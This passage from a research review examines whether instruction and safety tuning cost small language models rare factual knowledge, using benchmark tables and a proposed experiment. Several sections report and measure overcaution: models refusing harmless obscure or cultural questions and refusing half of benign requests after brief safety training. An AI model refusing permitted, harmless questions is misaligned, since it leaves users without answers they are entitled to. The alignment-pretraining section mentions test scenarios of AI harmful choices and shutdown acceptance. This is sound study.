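### Matched comparisons

The table collects results that compare two versions of the same model below 4 billion parameters. Scores are percentages unless the table states otherwise.

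| Model | Stage | Benchmark | Prompt | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Instruction tuning → DPO | PopQA | Same test suite | 12.7 → 12.3 | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO → RLVR | PopQA | Same test suite | 12.3 → 12.9 | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Instruction tuning → DPO | LAMBADA | Same test suite | 17.9 → 16.1 | *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* |
| OLMo 2 1B | Base → RLVR | Trace of documents read once | Document text, no chat template | 0.0221 → 0.0196 (log-probability) | Banaei and colleagues |
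| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Base → instruction tuning | 229 well-known facts | Same questions | 82.0 → 79.5 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Base → released version | MMLU-Pro | Possibly different | 28.7 → 28.1 | *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Base → released version | 12 benchmarks | Worked examples for base, chat template for tuned | 8.5 lost, 10.5 gained | Harmon and colleagues |
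| Qwen3 0.6B | Released version → Wolof version | Knowledge tasks | Same templates | 0.07 → 0.14 (scale of 0 to 1) | Lecorvé and colleagues |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Released version → Wolof version | Knowledge tasks | Same templates | 0.10 → 0.20 (scale of 0 to 1) | Lecorvé and colleagues |

Only Kaplan and colleagues' comparison tests factual recall with the same questions before and after instruction tuning, and they chose facts the model already knew well. The PopQA comparisons test rarer facts but start with models that have already been instruction-tuned. No row in the table shows how many rare facts a base model of this size loses when it is trained to be an assistant.

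### The missing experiment

Researchers could get a partial answer without training any models. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* lists four versions of each OLMo 2 model, from base to final, at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 has also released the pretraining text, so a researcher could count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each PopQA question, then test all 16 versions with the same prompts. This would supply the missing base score and show how the losses vary with the number of documents.

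Comparing the four models would be a less reliable test of size, because Ai2 did not tune them identically. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) shows that each size had its own set of preference pairs. The reinforcement learning algorithm also differed, and Ai2 averaged several training runs to make the larger base models but not the smallest. The family also has no model below 1 billion parameters.

In a full experiment, researchers would train new base models of, say, 0.3, 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same documents in the same order. They would insert invented facts 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 times each, spread throughout pretraining. Because the facts are invented, the researchers would know exactly how often each one appeared, and none could turn up in the tuning data. They would also train a second version of each base model without the inserted facts, to measure how often a model can guess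 the answers. Banaei and colleagues have shown that inserting invented facts works on a smaller scale. In their 1-billion-parameter model, the trace of a scientific paper grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 1 to 32.

Li's seven tiers are a less suitable measure of frequency here because they depend on models' answers, which tuning may already have affected.

The researchers would need to insert many facts because small models store so few. Suppose the smallest model encodes 10 percent of the facts at some frequency and tuning removes a fifth of those. Estimating that loss to within about 4 percentage points takes 400 encoded facts, so the researchers would have to insert 4,000 at each of six frequencies, or 24,000 in all. At 100 tokens per mention, these would add about 550 million tokens, a tiny share of a pretraining run of 4 trillion. The smallest model would probably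 encode none of the facts that appear only once, so the most informative frequencies would be those just above the point where models of each size begin to encode facts.

All four models would then go through the same instruction tuning, DPO and merging, at several learning rates so that the settings didn't favor one size. After each stage, the researchers would test every fact with a passage and with an ordinary question, as Google Research did, and record the probability of the right answer. They would also repeat instruction tuning with self-distillation. If that preserved the rare facts in the 0.3-billion-parameter model without weakening its new behavior, the model had the capacity for both. If the losses remained under every method and grew with the amount of information in the instruction data, displacement would become the more likely explanation.

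## Whether safety training uses up room for facts

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, could lower its factual scores in three ways. The model may refuse questions it could have answered, training may disturb the weights that store facts, or the new behavior may take up storage needed for facts. Only the third would force a developer to choose between safety and facts at a given model size.

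### How refusals change a score

Suppose a model can answer 20 of 100 questions correctly, and safety training makes it refuse 30 of the 100 at random. It now gives about 14 correct answers, which looks like forgetting because most benchmarks count a refusal as wrong. But it is still right on about 20 percent of the 70 questions it attempts.

Accuracy on attempted questions can also stay the same when a model forgets facts. Suppose training erases 5 of the 20 facts and teaches the model to refuse 25 questions, all of which it would have got wrong. It then gets 15 of the remaining 75 right, which is again 20 percent. Steady accuracy on attempted questions is therefore good evidence against forgetting only if the model attempts the same questions before and after training.

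### Refusals on questions about national attitudes

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse questions they could answer. The researchers gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys and asked them for the views of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, such as those on homosexuality and domestic violence, and 47 as benign, such as those on the importance of family.

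An answer scores 1 if it matches the national average and 0 if it is as far away as the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 4, for example, an answer of 3 where the average is 2.4 scores 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The table shows OLMo 3 32B's results on the sensitive questions when prompted to imagine being a citizen of the country.

| Version | Refused | Average score of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
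| After instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled between instruction tuning and RLVR, while the answers the model still gave became more accurate. The base model also failed to answer a fifth of the questions, so not every refusal comes from safety training. To check whether accuracy had risen only because the model refused the hardest questions, the researchers compared scores on questions that all four versions of the smaller OLMo 3 7B had answered. The average rose from 0.513 in the base version to 0.581 after DPO.

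The researchers also used the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers to calculate what it would have answered if it had not refused. On sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. The researchers conclude that safety training mostly blocks accurate answers rather than erasing the knowledge behind them.

But the two averages cover different questions, which could account for some of the gap. Models refused most often on homosexuality, where their answers were fairly accurate, and readily answered questions about gender equality, where they did badly. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the gap between the averages disappeared, although the withheld answers still scored better on a measure that compares the full spread of opinions.

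Model size did not predict how much more often a model refused sensitive questions than benign ones. Across 17 models of known size, the correlation was 0.169 (*p* = 0.517), though with so few models a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Within the OLMo 3 family, the gap in refusals was 25 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 10 for the 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-5 had almost no gap and gave the most accurate answers to sensitive questions, so a model can answer such questions accurately without refusing them unusually often.

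The refusal counts are uncertain because another language model made them. Human reviewers checked 500 supposed refusals and found that 27 percent contained an answer, often a disclaimer followed by a number. Correcting for such mistakes lowered the average gap across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points. The correction had the most effect on FANAR, which has 1.9 billion parameters and is the smallest model with a published size. Its gap shrank from 20.5 points to 1.9, so nearly all of its apparent caution about sensitive subjects came from labeling errors.

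Survey attitudes are also very different from rare facts, because a model can estimate attitudes from a general impression of a region. The withheld answers were only weakly specific to the country in the question. The scoring is also lenient, since always choosing the midpoint of the scale would get at least 0.5 on every question. The study is good evidence that later training can stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise give, but it does not show that rare facts survive that training.

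Researchers have linked refusal to particular signals inside some models. Safety training may change what a model outputs without fully changing what it represents, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that this is still only a hypothesis and is specific to particular models.

### Claude models that decline obscure questions

Li's benchmark directly tests knowledge of obscure facts, and some of the largest score drops between model generations coincide with more refusals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent. On the fifth of seven difficulty tiers, Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent.

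Li infers that Sonnet 4 probably retains most of its predecessor's factual knowledge and that refusals account for most of the gap. This is plausible but, as Li acknowledges, unproven, because the older model's answers do not show what the newer one has stored. Anthropic does not publish either model's size. The two models may also differ in pretraining, so this is not a comparison of one model before and after safety training.

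A comparison within one model is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses the same weights whether it answers immediately or reasons first, but it scored 11 points lower when it reasoned first. Li attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals. The model cannot have lost any facts between the two tests, so a change in its willingness to answer can apparently lower its score by about half the gap between the two Sonnet models.

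The scoring rule also affects how much a cautious model appears to know. When refusals and wrong answers both score zero, Claude Opus 4.7 performs like a model of 538 billion parameters. When each wrong answer loses two points, the estimate rises to 1.5 trillion for the same answers.

Li calls this an effect of safety tuning, but asking when a town in Maine was founded is harmless. The grader counted "I don't know" as a refusal. Half of the fifth-tier questions ask about a computer scientist and tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. Sonnet 4 may be following that instruction more strictly, or it may have learned to admit uncertainty. It would probably have got many of the refused questions wrong if it had answered them.

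Refusals hide little of what Google's smaller Gemma models know. When these models failed to answer correctly on the three hardest tiers, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97 percent of the time and refused the rest of the time. The mini and nano versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in only 3 to 4 percent of such cases and refused in the others. A low score is therefore better evidence of how much a small Gemma model can recall than of how much GPT-5 nano can.

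*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that removing the explicit statement of refusal from the answers in safety training examples made models refuse fewer harmless requests. Scores on MMLU did not change consistently, so a model's willingness to answer can apparently change without much effect on widely taught knowledge.

### Safety training that damages reasoning

Safety training can severely damage a model even when it adds very little information. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on three public safety datasets, each with about 1,000 examples written by other models or people. They then repeated the training with examples that s1.1-7B had rewritten in its own words.

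The table shows the results as percentages. The reasoning score averages two mathematics tests, a graduate-level science test and MMLU-Pro, which also has its own column.

| Training data | Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 11.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 20.1 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 11.0 | 98.4 |
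| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 7.6 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 4.3 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 18.9 | 98.4 |

Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the model's reasoning score by two-thirds, and rewriting the examples recovered most of the loss. Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss for R1-ACT but much less for STAR-1. Xie and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how much the training examples differ from what the model would have written itself.

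Two further experiments support this. In the first, as the researchers increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its earlier ones, and its accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. In the second, they kept the number at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, which raised accuracy from 29.0 to 66.4 percent. The exact figures are unreliable, since accuracy with 600 unrewritten examples was 16.4 percent in one experiment and 29.0 in the other, but the effect of rewriting is much larger than that difference.

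Rewritten examples are easier for the model to predict, so they also contain less new information. But a lack of storage can't explain the damage. Even if each example were 1,000 tokens long, the original set would contain only about a million bits at 1 bit per token, less than 0.01 percent of what a model this size could hold.

Lost facts cannot fully explain the low MMLU-Pro scores either. Random guessing should score about 10 percent, but the model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3 percent, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Replies were limited to 5,000 tokens, and some may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

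In another test, the researchers trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten DirectRefusal data using a form of LoRA. The model then scored 59.2 percent on reasoning and 98.7 percent on safety, so a model of this size had room for both. Training on the original data with LoRA left the safety scores unchanged, apparently because the model had learned nothing about safety, so the test does not isolate the benefit of rewriting.

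Training on the original DirectRefusal examples hurt the larger model less. On the three tests used for both models, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 69 percent and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 32 percent. A shortage of capacity would produce this difference, but so would interference, and the smaller model had plenty of room for so little data.

### Ten examples are enough to produce refusals

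Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each dataset. The table compares the results with those from the full datasets. Before any safety training, the model scored 38.3 percent on safety and refused none of the harmless requests in a test of excessive refusal.

| Dataset | Safety, 10 examples | Safety, full set | Harmless requests not refused, 10 examples | Harmless requests not refused, full set |
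|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Ten examples contain almost no information compared with the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. This fits the earlier finding that bringing out an existing ability takes far less information than teaching a new one. If so, learning to refuse takes hardly any additional storage.

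However, this model had probably already learned to refuse. Its developers built it from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 82.8 percent on the same safety tests, so their reasoning training seems to have weakened an existing tendency to refuse. The ten examples may have restored that tendency, so the result doesn't show how much storage a base model needs to learn it from scratch.

Models trained on ten examples also refused about half or more of the harmless requests. Training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests with normal answers, reduced this to about a fifth. Learning when not to refuse thus takes more examples than learning to refuse, but even the full set had only 959 examples.

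Smaller models also benefit from training on their own writing. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added safety reasoning to Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters before instruction tuning. At every size, models that were then tuned on their own reasoning were safer and more useful than those tuned on a stronger model's reasoning.

### Removing the conflict between safety and reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, treat the loss of reasoning as a conflict between training for safety and training for reasoning. At each step, they calculate the change to the weights that would improve safety and the change that would improve reasoning. If the safety change would make reasoning worse, they remove the part responsible.

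For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the safety change would raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1. If raising the second weight improves reasoning, the method raises only the first. It then adds the reasoning change separately. To a first approximation, this prevents the safety step from harming reasoning, but larger steps can still harm it.

They used this method to train reasoning models of four sizes. The table shows percentages before and after safety training. The general average covers MMLU, two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

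| Parameters | MMLU before | MMLU after | General average before | General average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.4 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.6 | 50.4 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 67.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| 671 billion | 86.6 | 85.3 | – | – |

The smallest model's average safety score rose from 31 to 83 percent, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points. Unlike in the early Anthropic experiments, being small did not lead to a larger loss, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost the most on MMLU. Other safety methods left the 1.5-billion-parameter model with MMLU scores between 37.3 and 43.5 percent, so the training method had more effect than having to fit safety into so few parameters.

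Removing the conflicting part of each step probably explains only some of this success. When the researchers skipped this removal for the 7-billion-parameter model, its mathematics score fell by 2.5 points and its programming score by 1.2. They also trained on general reasoning problems alongside the safety data, which also helps preserve those abilities.

Like replay, the method protects mainly what its data cover, so a safety step can still disturb rare facts that don't appear in the reasoning problems. MMLU scores would hardly reflect such losses, and they can also change for reasons unrelated to facts. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse in a more supportive way, and its MMLU score fell by about 4 points while its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose by about 3.

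### Adding safety documents to pretraining

Safety material more plausibly competes with facts for storage when developers include it in pretraining, because the model then sees far more of it and learns it at the same time as the facts. Under Gu and colleagues' account of how models divide their capacity, a message repeated in thousands of documents would be worth storing before a fact that appears in only a few.

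In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, such as a system that accepts being shut down. They wrote an average of 2,815 documents for each of 2,671 situations, in forms ranging from news articles to science fiction. Including these documents throughout training, as about 1 percent of the tokens, reduced the share of harmful choices in test scenarios from 45 to 9 percent.

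The table shows capability scores, in percent, after all models received the same instruction tuning and DPO. The average covers seven tests, including PopQA and MMLU.

| Pretraining data | Added safety text | PopQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | None | 11 | 53 | 49 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | None | 10 | 53 | 48 |
| Safety documents throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 10 | 51 | 45 |
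| Safety documents in the last tenth | 0.5 billion tokens | 11 | 47 | 47 |
| Safety documents in a short extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion tokens | 10 | 47 | 47 |

PopQA scores hardly changed, so they show no sign of a large loss of rare facts. A smaller loss could go unnoticed, because a drop from 11 to 10 percent would mean losing about a tenth of the correct answers. A one-point difference might also be unrelated to safety documents, since the model trained without most discussion of AI also scored 10 percent.

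At 1 bit per token, the 5.5 billion tokens of safety text would take up about 40 percent of what a model this size can store. The true share must be far lower, because thousands of documents repeat the same message about each situation. The researchers also added this text to the ordinary pretraining data without removing any of it, so the model had as much opportunity as before to learn facts.

The MMLU results don't fit the idea that safety text takes up room needed for facts. The score fell by 6 points when the researchers added 0.5 billion tokens of safety text late in training, but by only 2 points when they spread 11 times as much throughout training. If the text were displacing facts, the larger amount should have done more harm. Changing the training data late seems a likelier cause. However, the average over all seven tests fell most in the model that received more safety text, mainly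 because it lost 11 points each on a set of easy science questions and a test of everyday physical reasoning.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model under each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They describe the overall loss in performance as minor and MMLU scores as largely unchanged, which understates a 6-point fall. Training another model on the same amount of additional text about an unrelated subject would help show whether the safety content itself had any effect.

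The late documents were nearly as effective as the larger set. After instruction tuning and DPO, the model given documents only in the short extra stage made harmful choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model given them throughout training. A developer worried about room for facts could therefore use much less safety text, but would have to avoid the larger drop in MMLU.

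*Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote unsafe web text to give it a responsible context while keeping important facts, such as those about the Holocaust. On nine tests, including TriviaQA and MMLU, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on raw web text. One of them, SafeLM, is small, with 1.7 billion parameters according to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026).

However, TriviaQA mostly asks about fairly well-known facts, so the result provides little evidence about rare ones. Rewriting could also remove rare facts without any competition for storage. If it leaves out a detail that appears in only one document, the model cannot learn that detail.
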